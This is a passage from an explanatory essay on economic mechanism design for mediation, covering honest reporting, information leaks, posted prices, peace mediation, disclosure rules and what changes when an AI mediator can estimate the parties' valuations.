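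The parties must also report to the mediator separately, without seeing each other's reports. Myerson shows this with an example in which the item is worth $0 or $80 to the seller and $20 or $100 to the buyer. Of the honest plans that treat both sides alike, the one that closes the most deals has the $0 seller and the $100 buyer always trade, at $50. The $0 seller and the $20 buyer trade five times in six, at $20, and the $80 seller and the $100 buyer trade equally often, at $80. A $0 seller who doesn't know the buyer's report expects to gain $33.33 whether she tells the truth or claims $80, so she has no reason to lie. If she first learned that the buyer had reported $100, she would claim $80 and expect $66.67 instead of $50.

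### What competing firms can tell each other

Dai and Merotto (2026), in *When Is Mediated Communication Possible?*, worked out when competitors can share private information through a mediator that only talks. Each competitor would like the others to charge more, which might seem to leave little it could honestly tell the mediator. One of the paper's motivating cases is RealPage, whose software combined competing landlords' private data to recommend rents. The landlords' gains from such a service may come at their tenants' expense.

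In the paper's main example, each firm sets the price of its own version of a product. A firm that charges a earns

(a − C − c) × (D + d − a/2 + rA),

where A is the sum of its rivals' prices and r measures how readily customers switch. Everybody knows the common cost C and the common demand D. Only the firm knows its own cost shock c or its own demand shock d, depending on the version of the example. Its best price is D + C/2 + d + c/2 + rA, with A replaced by whatever it expects the rivals to charge, so a firm that expects high prices elsewhere sets a high price too.

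A firm's report affects its profit in two ways: it influences what rivals charge, and it determines what the firm learns about their prices before setting its own. Dai and Merotto show that this information is worth half the variance of the recommendations that follow the report, whatever the firm's true type. The mediator can therefore reward honest reports with information instead of money. This gives it less freedom than money would, because the information has to come from recommendations that all the firms are willing to follow.

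Suppose first that the firms' costs are private. A high-cost firm wants to charge more, but it will follow a recommendation to do so only if the size of the increase fits what it expects its rivals to charge. Any informative plan must therefore pair high-cost reports with high rival prices, on average. But a low-cost firm gains more from high rival prices than a high-cost firm does, because it earns a bigger margin on each customer the rivals drive away, so it would report a high cost. To prevent this, the mediator would have to pair low-cost reports with the high rival prices, and then the firms would not follow its recommendations. The only workable plan keeps expected rival prices the same after every report, so nobody learns anything. This holds for every distribution of costs, even if the mediator can make payments that depend on the reports.

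When firms have private information about demand instead of cost, a firm with high demand wants to charge more and also gains more from its rivals' high prices, so honesty and obedience no longer conflict. Dai and Merotto say that such firms' preferences have "aligned differences", while those of firms with private costs have "misaligned differences". The general test uses the product φ(ρφ + ψ), where φ is the effect of a player's type on its own best action, ρ is the effect of the others' actions on that best action, and ψ is the direct effect of type on how much the player gains when the others take higher actions. A negative product rules out any informative communication. The product is r for private demand and −r/4 for private cost.

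Even with aligned preferences, every firm would like its rivals to think demand is high. The mediator therefore asks each firm only whether its demand is above or below a cutoff. If all the reports are low, the mediator chooses at random between sending a blue message and a red one. Otherwise it always sends red. A firm that receives blue therefore knows that all its rivals have low demand and will charge little, while a firm that reports high always receives red and learns nothing. Reporting low thus leads to lower rival prices on average, but it also gives the firm information that helps it set its own price. A firm exactly at the cutoff is indifferent between the two reports, and every other firm prefers to report truthfully.

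This works only if some firms are willing to accept the exchange. The firm with the lowest possible demand gains least from high rival prices, so it is the easiest to persuade, and some communication is possible exactly when

μ − θ_L > [2D + (2r(n − 1) − 1)C + 2μ] / [3 − 2r(n − 1)],

where n is the number of firms, μ is the average demand shock and θ_L is the lowest possible one. (The formula assumes that demand is high enough for no firm to price below cost.) Take two firms with r = 1/4, D = 1 and an average shock of zero. If the common cost is 2, the lowest shock must be more than 0.4 below the average. If the cost is 1, it must be more than 0.6 below. Lower costs mean fatter margins, so the firms have more to gain from pushing up each other's prices, while the information is worth no more than before. More firms or higher demand also make communication harder.

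In this example, nobody learns anything if the firms announce their demand directly to one another. Each firm hears its rivals' announcements no matter what it says, so nothing rewards it for reporting low demand. The mediator succeeds because it can make what a firm hears depend on what that firm reported.

When communication is possible, it makes no type of firm worse off, and some plan makes every type strictly better off. Dai and Merotto compare a mediator that has to ask firms for their types with one that can see the types directly, and with firms that agree to share their data before they know what it will show. The last two arrangements reach the same maximum total profit. The mediator that has to ask falls short of it unless sharing can't raise total profit at all. If this mediator revealed everything to everyone, each firm would get the same information whatever it reported, and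 would claim high demand. To reward firms that report low demand, it has to withhold some information from the others.

Sometimes the whole benefit of sharing information is lost when a mediator can only talk. Suppose each firm has private information about the quality of its product, which raises both demand and cost. Let w be the weight of quality in demand and 1 − w its weight in cost. With two firms and r = 1/4, sharing would raise total profit whenever w exceeds about 0.09, but the firms won't report honestly unless w is at least 1/3. For values of w in between, the firms would agree in advance to share data, but once each knows its own quality, no mediator that can only talk can get them to reveal it.

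### Why a peacemaker may have to hide weakness

Governments often can't submit to an arbitrator, because nobody has the power to enforce the ruling. In *Mediation and Peace*, Hörner, Morelli and Squintani (2015) asked how much they lose as a result. In their model, two states divide something worth 1, and each state privately knows whether it is strong or weak. War destroys part of the value, and a strong state fighting a weak one wins more than half of what is left.

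Suppose that war destroys a fifth of the value, that a strong state wins three quarters of the rest against a weak one, and that each state is strong with probability 0.4. A strong state then gets 0.6 by fighting a weak one, which gets 0.2, and two equally matched states get 0.4 each. If someone proposes equal shares, a strong state refuses, because it expects 0.52 from fighting an opponent of unknown strength. Without an exchange of information, the best equilibrium leads to war 40 per cent of the time. The table, calculated from the paper's formulas, shows how much better the states can do.

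| | Arbitrator who can enforce | Mediator who can only propose | Direct talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both weak | Equal shares | Equal shares | Equal shares |
| One strong, one weak | 0.575 to the strong side | 0.6 to the strong side three times in four, otherwise equal shares | 0.6 to the strong side |
| Both strong | Equal shares 3 times in 8, otherwise war | Equal shares 3 times in 8, otherwise war | Equal shares 1 time in 6, otherwise war |
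| Overall chance of war | 10% | 10% | 13.3% |

War between two strong states is needed to keep weak states honest. If two strong states could always settle, a weak state would claim to be strong, collect the larger share from weak opponents and lose nothing against strong ones.

A mediator can't use the arbitrator's award of 0.575, because a strong state that received this proposal would realize that its opponent was weak and fight for 0.6. When a strong state faces a weak one, the mediator instead offers the strong state 0.6 three quarters of the time and equal shares the rest of the time, which also averages 0.575. A strong state will accept equal shares because it can't tell whether its opponent is weak or strong. The probability that the opponent is weak and the mediator offers equal shares is 0.6 × 1/4 = 0.15, and the probability that the opponent is strong and the mediator offers equal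 shares is 0.4 × 3/8 = 0.15. Since the two cases are equally likely, fighting is worth (0.6 + 0.4)/2 = 0.5 on average, no more than the offer.

In direct talks, a strong state would know when its opponent was weak and would insist on 0.6 every time. Weak states would then be more tempted to claim strength, and discouraging them would require more wars between strong states. The mediator's advantage depends on meeting each side separately and keeping what it hears private, as Henry Kissinger did in his shuttle diplomacy in the Middle East.

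Hörner and colleagues prove that in their model, an arbitrator with full enforcement power never prevents more wars than the best mediator. For some parameters, both sides would accept the arbitrator's award even without enforcement. For others, such as those in the table, the mediator makes up for its inability to enforce a settlement by leaving a strong side unsure whether its opponent is weak.

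The mediator sometimes has to leave weak states with the same uncertainty about each other. Suppose that only a fifth of states are strong and that a strong one expects 0.56 from fighting a weak one, with war still destroying a fifth of the value. The arbitrator's best rule gives two weak states equal shares and usually splits a mixed pair 0.56 to 0.44. An honest strong state then expects 0.528. If it claims to be weak and accepts every proposal, it expects only 0.487. But if it claims to be weak and then fights whenever the mediator proposes equal shares, it expects 0.535. This double deviation is profitable because equal shares reveal that the opponent is weak. The mediator can prevent it by giving two weak states the unequal split in, say, a fifth of cases, with a coin toss deciding who gets more. A strong state posing as weak then can't tell whether an offer of 0.44 means its opponent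 is strong, in which case it should accept, or weak, in which case it should fight.

All this requires a mediator that will quit when both sides claim to be strong, even though both would then accept equal shares. Few human peacemakers would find that easy. Hörner and colleagues cite evidence that mediators and disputants see the value of a credible threat to quit, but concede that without such a threat a mediator may do no better than direct talks. An arbitrator who always imposed peace would do even worse, because the states would refuse to take part.

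### When a go-between adds nothing

In Fey and Ramsay's *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?* (2010), confidential mediation achieves nothing that direct talks could not. In their model each state is unsure how costly the other would find a war, but both know each side's chance of winning.

Their example starts with one country making a single take-it-or-leave-it demand for a share of a prize worth 1. The country would win a war with probability 0.4, at a cost of 0.1. War would cost its opponent either 0.1 or 0.5, which are equally likely, and only the opponent knows which. A demand for 0.5 is sure to succeed. A demand for 0.9 succeeds only against the high-cost opponent, but it brings 0.6 on average, so the country makes it and war follows half the time. Talking beforehand doesn't help, because the high-cost opponent would claim that its costs were low in order to face the smaller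 demand. It would tell a mediator the same thing if the mediator were going to pass it on. If the mediator passes nothing on, the country knows no more than before and still demands 0.9.

The general theorem covers a mediator with any preferences and any bargaining procedure in which both sides can refuse the final settlement. The proof replaces the mediator with an open conversation. Each state announces its costs and a random number between 0 and 1. They add the two numbers and drop the whole-number part of the sum. The result is a random draw that neither state could have rigged, and they use it to choose a recommendation as the mediator would have. If either state departs from this, both reject the settlement and go to war. The states face the same odds as they did with the mediator, so they have the same reason to be honest.

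The theorem and Hörner and colleagues' result are compatible because they concern different kinds of private information. A state's cost of fighting affects only its own payoff from war, so an opponent who learns it still expects the same from fighting and will still accept any settlement it would have accepted before. A state's strength affects both sides' payoffs. A strong state may accept an even split while it is unsure of its opponent's strength, but refuse one once it knows the opponent is weak. A mediator has something useful to hide only when the private information is of this second kind.

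The right to refuse at the end also matters. In chicken, a player who learns that the other will concede can hold firm and get 7. If the other could still cancel the arrangement, that threat might keep both players to a plan they had made openly. Fey and Ramsay accept that mediators can help in games like this, where players need to coordinate. Their proof also relies on a rather fragile threat. If one state deviates, both must reject a deal that both might prefer to war, and each is willing to reject it only because it expects the other to.

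The sceptical result is more relevant to a sale between strangers when each party's valuation is a matter of taste or need. A seller who learns that the buyer would pay 0.9 knows how much she might ask for, but the object is still worth the same to her if she keeps it. This fits the uniform example, in which the buyer and seller can reach the best feasible result without a mediator. Fey and Ramsay also note that Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite proved a similar result in 1989 for sealed bids between one buyer and one seller. A lawsuit is more like the conflict between strong and weak states. A damaging document held by the defendant lowers what the defendant can expect at trial and raises what the plaintiff can expect, so a plaintiff who found out about it might reject a settlement that had looked acceptable. An AI mediator that keeps the document secret could therefore settle cases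 that would go to court if the parties talked openly.

The historical evidence slightly favours the sceptics. Fey and Ramsay reanalysed data on 688 international crises in which earlier researchers had found that mediation helped. They found that mediators who only carried information had no significant effect on whether a dispute ended, while other forms of mediation had a positive effect. But states may use go-betweens for particular kinds of dispute, and governments are usually uncertain about both an opponent's strength and its resolve. Fey and Ramsay also cite Burcu Savun's estimate that mediation succeeds about 40 per cent of the time when the mediator has good information of its own and about 1 per cent when it has none. Savun measured that information by embassies, trade and alliances, all of which could also give a mediator leverage.

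All of these models assume that the parties know their own types before mediation starts. In Gottardi and Mezzetti's *Shuttle Diplomacy* (2024), each party is still unsure what a settlement is worth to it. The mediator goes back and forth between the parties, proposing terms and helping each one gradually and privately learn its value. This always allows them to reach an efficient settlement, whereas a mediator who does everything in a single step can't guarantee one.

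## What can the mediator tell each side, and when?

After hearing both sides, a mediator usually responds, perhaps by hinting that there is room to negotiate, proposing a price, or announcing that there is no deal. Any of these responses gives one side some information about what the other reported, and the other side knows this when it decides what to report. The messages are therefore part of the mechanism, like the price, and any check of whether honest reporting is in each side's interest has to include them.

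Let V(b, b′) be the gain that a buyer with valuation b expects if he reports b′, including the effects of how the seller responds to messages that depend on b′. The buyer reports honestly if V(b, b) ≥ V(b, b′) for every false b′, and the seller's condition is analogous. A rule that meets these conditions when the mediator reveals nothing can fail them if the mediator starts giving hints.

### A hint before the seller names her price

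Suppose a seller with cost 0.4 names one price, which the buyer accepts or refuses. If she knows only that his valuation is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, a price of p earns her p − 0.4 with probability 1 − p, and her best price is 0.7. Suppose instead that the mediator has already spoken to the buyer and tells her that his valuation is above 0.8. Any price up to 0.8 is certain to sell, and going higher loses more in missed sales than it gains, so she asks 0.8. The disclosure reduces the gain of a buyer with a valuation of 0.9 from 0.2 to 0.1.

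The hint helps the seller only if the buyer doesn't expect it. If he does, he tells the mediator that his valuation is below 0.8. If the seller believes this, she asks only 0.6, and he gains 0.3. Averaged over all possible sellers, his expected gain is 0.07 if he admits to a high valuation, 0.24 if he denies it, and 0.16 if the mediator passes nothing on. Every buyer with a valuation above 0.8 therefore denies it, so the seller learns to ignore the message and goes back to asking 0.7.

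A leak also gives a party reason to lie under a mechanism that otherwise makes honesty the best strategy. The best rule without a subsidy closes a sale when the buyer's reported value, b′, is at least the seller's reported cost, s′, plus 1/4. The price is (s′ + b′ + 0.5)/3. If the seller's cost is 0.4, the buyer's value is 0.9 and both report honestly, they trade at 0.6. If the mediator shows the seller the buyer's report before she makes her own, she claims a cost of 0.65, the highest that still allows the sale, and the price rises to 0.683.

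A buyer who expects this can treat his report as an offer. If he reports r, the seller will push the price to (2r + 0.25)/3 and accept whenever that covers her cost. The best such price for a buyer with a value of 0.9 is 0.45, so he reports 0.55. He then no longer trades with sellers whose costs are between 0.45 and 0.65, although he would have under the sealed rule. When all buyers do this, the expected gains from trade fall from 9/64 to 1/8.

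### Rules that survive any leak

With a posted price of 0.5, the same leak changes nothing. A seller whose valuation is 0.4 wants to sell at 0.5 whatever she knows about the buyer, and she can't raise the price if she learns that he would pay more. The buyer therefore has no reason to hide his valuation.

Very few other rules have this property, because honesty is a dominant strategy only if the mediator uses posted prices or lotteries over them. *Robust Trading Mechanisms* (Hagerty and Rogerson, 1987) proved this under some technical conditions, which *Optimal robust bilateral trade* (Čopič and Ponsatí, 2016) later removed. The result assumes that either side can still refuse after seeing the terms and that no money enters or leaves the deal.

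The reasoning extends the earlier argument about information rents. There, a buyer's expected surplus had to rise with his valuation at a rate equal to his average chance of trading. If honesty must be best whatever the other side reports, the same has to hold separately for each report the other side could make. Let φ(s, b) be the chance of a sale when the reports are s and b. The seller's gain must then be the integral of φ(z, b) as z runs from s to b, and the buyer's gain must be the integral of φ(s, z) over the same range. Together they share exactly what the sale creates, so

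(b − s) × φ(s, b) = ∫ₛᵇ [φ(z, b) + φ(s, z)] dz.

Every solution has the form φ(s, b) = F(b) − F(s) for some increasing function F. This is the chance that a price drawn at random from the distribution F falls between the seller's cost and the buyer's valuation. Any leakproof rule therefore gives the parties the same gains as a price chosen without using their reports.

Some of these rules don't look like posted prices at all. Čopič and Ponsatí give one that proposes the midpoint, (s′ + b′)/2, but lets the sale go ahead only with probability b′ − s′. A seller with cost s who faces a report of b expects

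(b − s′) × ((s′ + b)/2 − s),

which is largest at s′ = s, so she tells the truth even if she has seen the buyer's report. A seller at 0.4 and a buyer at 0.9 trade half the time, at 0.65. They would do equally well on average if the mediator drew a price at random between 0 and 1 and asked who was willing. Over all pairs this yields gains of only 1/12, because many of the random prices are bad ones. A fixed price of 0.5 yields 1/8.

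So a leakproof mediator achieves a ninth less than the 9/64 it could achieve by keeping the reports secret, but neither side gains by spying on the other, bribing the mediator's staff, or buying an AI model to predict the other's limit. The mediator also doesn't need to know what the parties believe about each other, although it needs some idea of the likely valuations to pick a good price. As Čopič and Ponsatí point out, a posted price also reveals very little beyond both sides' willingness to trade at it.

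The result holds in some other settings too. Crawford (2015), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Level-k Bilateral Trading*, found that only random posted prices keep traders honest when they think a limited number of steps ahead about each other and the mediator can't observe how many. Hagen and Hernando-Veciana (2021), in *Multidimensional Bargaining and Posted Prices*, extended the result to bargaining over quantities of several goods, for mechanisms that don't use chance. One way to avoid the restriction to posted prices is to let the mediator run a surplus, as in money burning. Schwartz and Wen (2018), in *Robust Trading Mechanisms with Budget Surplus and Partial Trade*, found such a mechanism with higher expected gains than any posted price.

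### Messages that both sides can hear before signing

Requiring honesty to be a dominant strategy is demanding, because honesty must remain each party's best choice no matter what information leaks. If the mediator controls what the parties hear, it may be enough that neither side would want to change its message after hearing what the mediator actually passes on.

Green and Laffont (1987), in *Posterior Implementability in a Two-Person Decision Problem*, studied this weaker requirement. They had in mind negotiations in which the parties talk before signing a contract and either can change its mind until the signing. A decision rule is posterior implementable if each side's message is still its best one after it has seen the other's message and inferred what it can from it.

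The sealed-bid version of the midpoint rule fails this test. In the equilibrium from Chatterjee and Samuelson, a buyer who values the item at 0.9 bids 0.683, and a seller who values it at 0.4 asks 0.517. If the mediator reveals both figures before anyone signs, the buyer will want to cut his bid to 0.517. A posted price passes, because a buyer who has accepted 0.5 doesn't want to withdraw when he learns that the seller accepted it too.

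Green and Laffont note that when each party's information concerns only its own valuation, as in the sale, their test is as strict as one in which the parties know everything about each other. The test is less strict when one side's information also affects what the deal is worth to the other.

Suppose two firms are considering a joint venture, and each has done its own market study. The results, x and y, are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The venture would bring the first firm 2x + y − 1.5 and the second firm 2y + x − 1.5. The mediator asks each firm for a yes or a no and passes the answers on, and the venture goes ahead if both say yes. In equilibrium, each firm says yes if its own result is at least 0.4. If a firm's result is exactly 0.4 and it hears a yes, it infers that the other firm's result averages 0.7. Its expected gain is then 0.8 + 0.7 − 1.5 =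 0, so it is just willing to sign.

Suppose the first firm has a result of 0.42 and the second has 0.62. When the first firm hears "yes", it expects to gain 0.04, so it signs. If the mediator had passed on the exact figure of 0.62, the first firm would have seen that it stood to lose 0.04 and refused, although the venture is worth 0.12 to the two firms together. The vague message makes this worthwhile deal possible, but if the results were 0.42 and 0.45, both firms would sign and lose money.

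Green and Laffont prove that for two parties and a single yes-or-no decision, every posterior implementable rule is about this crude. It can have essentially only two outcomes. As one party's information improves, the result required from the other to cross the boundary between these outcomes stays the same or drops in steps. Each party picks from a short list of messages. A longer list allows a finer decision but makes it harder to keep both parties content with the messages they chose.

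The revelation principle therefore doesn't hold when the parties can see each other's messages. It lets the mediator ask for exact valuations only if they are kept from the other side. An AI mediator that interviews each side at length and then circulates a summary of both positions can't rely on the principle. Green and Laffont left for later work the case in which a central agent hears the messages and the parties see only its decision. They expected the parties to learn less in that case, so the mediator should have more freedom.

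### Saying nothing until the offers meet

Someone who makes a concession in face-to-face bargaining accepts a worse deal and also shows that they are willing to concede, which invites the other side to wait for more. John Dunlop, a former US Secretary of Labor, described how a mediator avoids this problem. The mediator gets each side to accept a proposal in confidence, on condition that the other does too, and then tells them both that they have already agreed.

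In *Mediation*, Jarque, Ponsatí and Sákovics (2003) quote Dunlop and turn his description into a model. Two impatient parties divide a sum of money, and each privately knows the smallest share it would accept. They can send offers to the mediator at any time. The mediator keeps every offer secret until two are compatible, then announces the agreement. A concession that doesn't lead to a deal therefore reveals nothing to the other side.

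The parties can't withdraw an offer. Without this rule, as Jarque and colleagues explain, each side would offer a compromise only for an instant, to see whether the other was offering it too, and then retract it. Software agents could do this thousands of times an hour, so an AI mediator would need the rule even more than a human one.

Secrecy makes compromises possible, but allowing more of them isn't always better. Jarque and colleagues computed equilibria in which one side can get a quarter of the money, three quarters, or various shares in between. The table shows a case in which each party's minimum share is equally likely to be anything from 0.1875 to 0.75.

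| Splits in use | Average welfare |
|---|---|
| Only the two extremes | 0.034 |
| The extremes and an equal split | 0.095 |
| The extremes and three compromises | 0.063 |
| The extremes and seven compromises | 0.034 |

An equal split nearly triples welfare. Adding more compromises lets more pairs agree eventually, but each party then concedes in smaller steps, and the delay cancels the benefit. With seven compromises, the parties do no better than with none. A mediator that can propose any figure to the nearest cent might therefore do better to offer a short menu. The mediator also can't force the parties to use its help, because there is always an equilibrium in which both ignore the compromises and hold out for an extreme.

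Čopič and Ponsatí applied the same idea to a sale at any price in *Robust bilateral trade and mediated bargaining* (2008). An earlier version forms part of Čopič's doctoral thesis, *Robust Bilateral Trade and an Essay on Awareness as an Equilibrium Notion* (2006), which works through the uniform example. In its simplest equilibrium, at time t the seller asks s + e⁻ᵗ/2 and the buyer bids b − e⁻ᵗ/2. They trade at the midpoint of s and b, when e⁻ᵗ = b − s. Gains at time t are discounted by a factor of e⁻ᵗ, so a seller with s = 0.4 and a buyer with b = 0.9 trade at 0.65 after a delay that halves the value of the deal to both.

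Neither side could use a leak here. Suppose the seller finds out the buyer's valuation, b. She knows how his bid will rise, so she only has to choose when to accept it. With x standing for e⁻ᵗ, accepting at time t is worth

x × (b − x/2 − s),

which is largest at x = b − s, the moment at which she would have agreed anyway. The longer the silence lasts, the more certain each side can be that the gap between their valuations is small, but this doesn't change what either wants to do.

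The delay serves the same purpose as the midpoint rule's random refusals. Every worthwhile deal eventually goes through, but the expected gains after allowing for the delay are again 1/12. Other equilibria of the same procedure reach 1/10 or come arbitrarily close to the posted price's 1/8. The slow procedure does better than any posted price if the parties dislike risk enough, which in Čopič's model means that their utility is the gain raised to a power below one half. Delay also has a practical advantage over a lottery, because parties who lose a lottery would still like to trade, whereas nobody can recover time already spent. Čopič compares the mediator to a stock exchange's closed order book and notes that Nasdaq and the Frankfurt and Stockholm exchanges accepted hidden orders.

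It can also help to keep information from whoever proposes the price. Yamaguchi (2025), in *Bilateral Bargaining with a Biased Intermediary*, considers an estate agent or art dealer who earns a percentage of the sale price and so wants it to be high. The seller and buyer each have one of two valuations and report them to a separate communication device, which privately recommends a price to the agent. The agent can propose a different one. A seller who set the price herself would never go below her own valuation. The agent doesn't know that valuation, so the device's recommendation can sometimes lead the agent to propose a low price that the seller may or may not accept. When commissions are small, this uncertainty makes higher total gains possible than if the seller made the offer. When commissions are large, the agent always proposes the high price and the advantage disappears. A company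 that charges commission on AI-mediated sales might therefore separate the model that receives the reports from the one that proposes terms.

### What the parties can work out from the price

Even a mediator that announces only the final price reveals a lot. Under the best rule for the uniform example, the price is (s + b)/3 + 1/6, so each side can work out the other's valuation, just as it can under the midpoint rule. A seller with cost 0.4 who hears a price of 0.6 can calculate that b = 3 × 0.6 − 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.9. If either side could still reopen the bargaining at this point, announcing the price would amount to disclosing both reports in full.

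An announcement that there is no deal reveals much less. A seller at 0.4 learns only that the buyer's valuation is below 0.65. There is still a 38 per cent chance that it is above 0.4, which would tempt her to contact him directly.

The mediator can make the price less revealing without giving either side a new reason to lie. Each party's incentive to be honest depends on what it expects to pay or receive on average for each report it might make, and many payment rules produce the same averages. Myerson and Satterthwaite note this when they construct their own rule, under which the buyer pays something even if he doesn't get the object.

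Suppose the mediator adds a random amount between −0.05 and 0.05 to the price after receiving the reports. A seller at 0.4 who now sees a price of 0.6 can conclude only that the buyer's valuation is at least 0.75. This small amount of noise hides a wide range of valuations because a change of 0.01 in the price corresponds to a change of 0.03 in the buyer's valuation.

The drawback is that someone may regret the deal. A buyer who values the good at 0.3 and meets a seller with zero cost should pay 0.267, but with noise he may have to pay as much as 0.317. Individual rationality, as defined earlier, permits an occasional loss like this. But if he can still refuse after seeing the price, he will reject the prices that lose him money and accept the rest, which changes the averages and brings back the reason to lie. Noisy prices therefore suit arbitration better than mediation, because in arbitration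 the parties have bound themselves in advance.

A mediator with money of its own can hide the price without causing regret. When a sale goes through under the best rule, the mediator charges the buyer b/2 + 1/8 and pays the seller s/2 + 3/8. These are the averages that each would have paid or received anyway, so both still do best to be honest, and neither ever loses by the deal. Each party's payment depends only on its own report, so each learns only that the sale went through. If the buyer values the item at 0.9 and the seller values it at 0.2, the mediator collects 0.575, pays out 0.475 and keeps 0.1. If the seller instead values it at 0.6, the mediator pays out 0.675 and loses 0.1.

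These amounts cancel out on average, so the mediator needs a reserve but no permanent subsidy. However, the mediator now has a financial interest in what the parties report, and colluding parties could drain the reserve. For instance, if they report 0.25 and 0.5, they take 0.125 from it every time.

### Disclosure after the deal

A party also cares about what others learn once the deal is done. A developer who buys the first of several adjoining plots through a mediator doesn't want the other owners to know how much the site is worth to him. If the mediator publishes a price that rises with the value he reports, he has a further reason to understate that value.

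*Mechanism Design with Aftermarkets* (Dworczak 2020) works out what a mechanism can safely publish when the winner of an object goes on to deal with outsiders. To win, a buyer must report a valuation above some threshold, such as a reserve price or the next-highest bid. Under a "cutoff rule", the published information depends on that threshold and not on how far above it the winner's report was, so the report affects whether he wins but not what outsiders learn if he does. If buyers with higher valuations gain at least as much from winning, cutoff rules are the only rules that, with suitable payments, make honest reporting an equilibrium whatever happens afterwards and whatever outsiders believed beforehand.

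For example, in a second-price auction the winner pays the second-highest bid, so the auctioneer can publish the price. In a first-price auction the price is the winner's own bid, and publishing it would give bidders a reason to change their bids.

This doesn't carry over neatly to a sale in which both sides have secrets. Under the best rule, the buyer's value has to exceed a threshold of s + 1/4, where s is the seller's cost. The mediator could publish that threshold without harming the buyer, but anyone who read it could work out the seller's cost. Publishing the seller's threshold, b − 1/4, would likewise reveal the buyer's value, b. A posted price is a threshold that doesn't depend on either side's secret, so publishing it exposes neither.

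Dworczak finds that when there is only one possible buyer, the best cutoff rule publishes nothing, whatever the designer wants to achieve. The designer can already influence what outsiders believe by choosing the odds of different thresholds, so announcing which one came up adds nothing. Dworczak compares this with a 2006 result from Giacomo Calzolari and Alessandro Pavan about someone who deals with two parties in turn. Under certain conditions, the first party does best to tell the second nothing. With several competing buyers, some disclosure can be worthwhile.

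The difficulty of honest disclosure also depends on which buyers benefit most from a reputation for high valuations. If the winner may resell the object, buyers with low valuations benefit most, because the reputation helps them get a better resale price. This tempts them to exaggerate, which makes disclosure difficult. Disclosure is easier when buyers with high valuations gain the most from being known for them.

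If mediation fails, what the parties have learned can affect the dispute that follows. Dworczak cites work by Balzer and Schneider on disputes that escalate when the parties don't settle. In that work, the designer's disclosures influence how each side fares after escalation. A mediator in a commercial dispute has to consider what information each side would take from the mediation into court.

Dworczak's results cover outsiders, and he notes that matters get more complicated when the same parties meet again. Even a posted price can then stop being leakproof. Suppose a seller with cost 0.4 has two identical objects. The mediator posts a price of 0.5 for the first, and the seller sets the price of the second. If the buyer accepts the first offer, the seller learns that his valuation is at least 0.5, but she asks 0.7 for the second object, as she would have anyway. If he refuses and she takes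 the refusal to mean that his valuation is below 0.5, she asks only 0.45.

A buyer with a value of 0.6 would gain 0.1 by accepting the first offer and nothing from the second, but if he refuses the first, he gains 0.15 on the second object. Every buyer between 0.5 and 0.75 has a reason to refuse a price he would accept in a single sale. The mediator can't hide the refusal, because the seller was willing to sell and no sale took place. It can remove the incentive to refuse by committing in advance to post a price of 0.5 for both objects.

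The table lists what a mediator can say at each stage while keeping both sides honest. The gains are for the uniform example.

| Stage | What the mediator can say | Condition | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the reports | Anything about the other side | The price is posted, so no report can change it | Gains of 1/8 instead of 9/64 |
| After the reports, before signing | Coarse answers, such as yes or no | Each side still stands by its answer after hearing the other's | Some good deals fail and some bad ones go through |
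| During a series of offers | Nothing until two offers are compatible | Nobody can withdraw an offer | Delay |
| With the outcome: exact price | The price, or that there is no deal | Neither side can reopen the bargaining | Each side can work out the other's valuation |
| With the outcome: noisy price | A price with a random amount added | Both sides are bound before they see it | A party may regret the deal |
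| With the outcome: separate payments | To each side, only its own payment | The mediator has a reserve and the parties don't collude | The mediator gains or loses on each deal |
| After the deal, to outsiders | That a sale took place, or a threshold that the winner could not influence | The threshold doesn't reveal the other party's valuation | Outsiders learn little about what the object is worth |

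## What changes if the AI knows more than the parties tell it?

So far the mediator has known only what the parties reported and how likely different valuations are. An AI system may know more. It can use messages a buyer wrote for other purposes to estimate what he would pay, it can check documents, and it may understand a dispute well enough to tell a party what settling is worth to them.

### Estimating what each side would accept

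The impossibility theorem depends on a buyer at 0.9 being able to pass for a buyer at 0.6. If the mediator could see both valuations, misreporting would have no effect. With a seller at 0.4 and a buyer at 0.9, it would propose 0.65 as a final offer. Both would accept, because each gains at that price and nothing they say could change it. Gottardi and Mezzetti note in a footnote that such a mediator can propose a mutually acceptable price whenever one exists. In the uniform example, the expected gains from trade are then the full 1/6.

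A mediator that knows the parties' valuations can also leave them with less. If it relies on their reports and closes every worthwhile deal, it has to leave a buyer who values the item at 0.9 an expected gain of at least 0.405, or he will lie about his valuation. If it can see his valuation, it can offer him a price of 0.89, and he will still accept for a gain of 0.01.

The benchmark for a mediator that sees the parties' types but can only make recommendations is the Bayes correlated equilibrium, which comes from Bergemann and Morris (2016), in *Bayes correlated equilibrium and the comparison of information structures in games*. The mediator may also see facts that neither party knows. Its plan is a Bayes correlated equilibrium if each party does best to obey, given its own type and its recommendation. In the notation used for communication equilibrium, the condition is

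U(t; t, obey) ≥ U(t; t, d) for every t and d.

A communication equilibrium also had to satisfy this condition for every false report r. Here the parties report nothing, so the mediator only has to prevent disobedience. *Information Design in Multi-stage Games* (2021) points out, for games with several stages, that an "omniscient" mediator can always copy one that relies on reports. Knowing more therefore never reduces what a mediator can achieve.

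Obedience can still be a serious constraint. *Information Design* (Bergemann and Morris, 2019) gives the example of a firm considering an investment that gains 0.55 in good conditions and loses 1 in bad ones. Good and bad conditions are equally likely, so the firm won't invest on its own. A mediator that can see the conditions wants it to invest regardless, as a broker on commission might. The mediator recommends investing whenever conditions are good and 55 per cent of the time when they are bad. The firm breaks even on average by obeying, so it follows the recommendations and invests 77.5 per cent of the time overall.

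Suppose the firm now has a private forecast that is right 80 per cent of the time. A mediator that sees the forecast can get the firm to invest at most 65.5 per cent of the time. It always tells an optimistic firm to invest, and it gives a pessimistic firm more reliable advice, wrongly recommending investment in only 13.75 per cent of bad cases. A mediator that has to ask for the forecast can't use this plan, because an optimistic firm would claim to be pessimistic to get the better advice, which would raise its expected gain from 0.24 to about 0.41. This mediator can get the firm to invest at most 59 per cent of the time.

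Real systems estimate valuations instead of seeing them, and an estimate may describe a population of bidders or one person. *Setting Optimal Reserve Prices using Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) uses about 65,800 car auctions to train a model that reads a listing and estimates the distribution of what bidders would pay. Such a model would help a mediator choose its rule, but it wouldn't show whether this buyer's valuation is 0.9 or 0.6, so the impossibility theorem would still apply in full.

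A model needs data about a person to estimate that person's limit, but it may need surprisingly little. In *When Agents Shop for You* (Alavi and Nozari, 2026), a language model shopped for headphones on behalf of consumers whose limits ranged from $50 to $500. Some agents received a description of the consumer, such as a consultant who travels a lot, but not the limit. Others received only the limit and an order to keep it secret. A second model then read the conversation with the seller's agent and guessed the limit.

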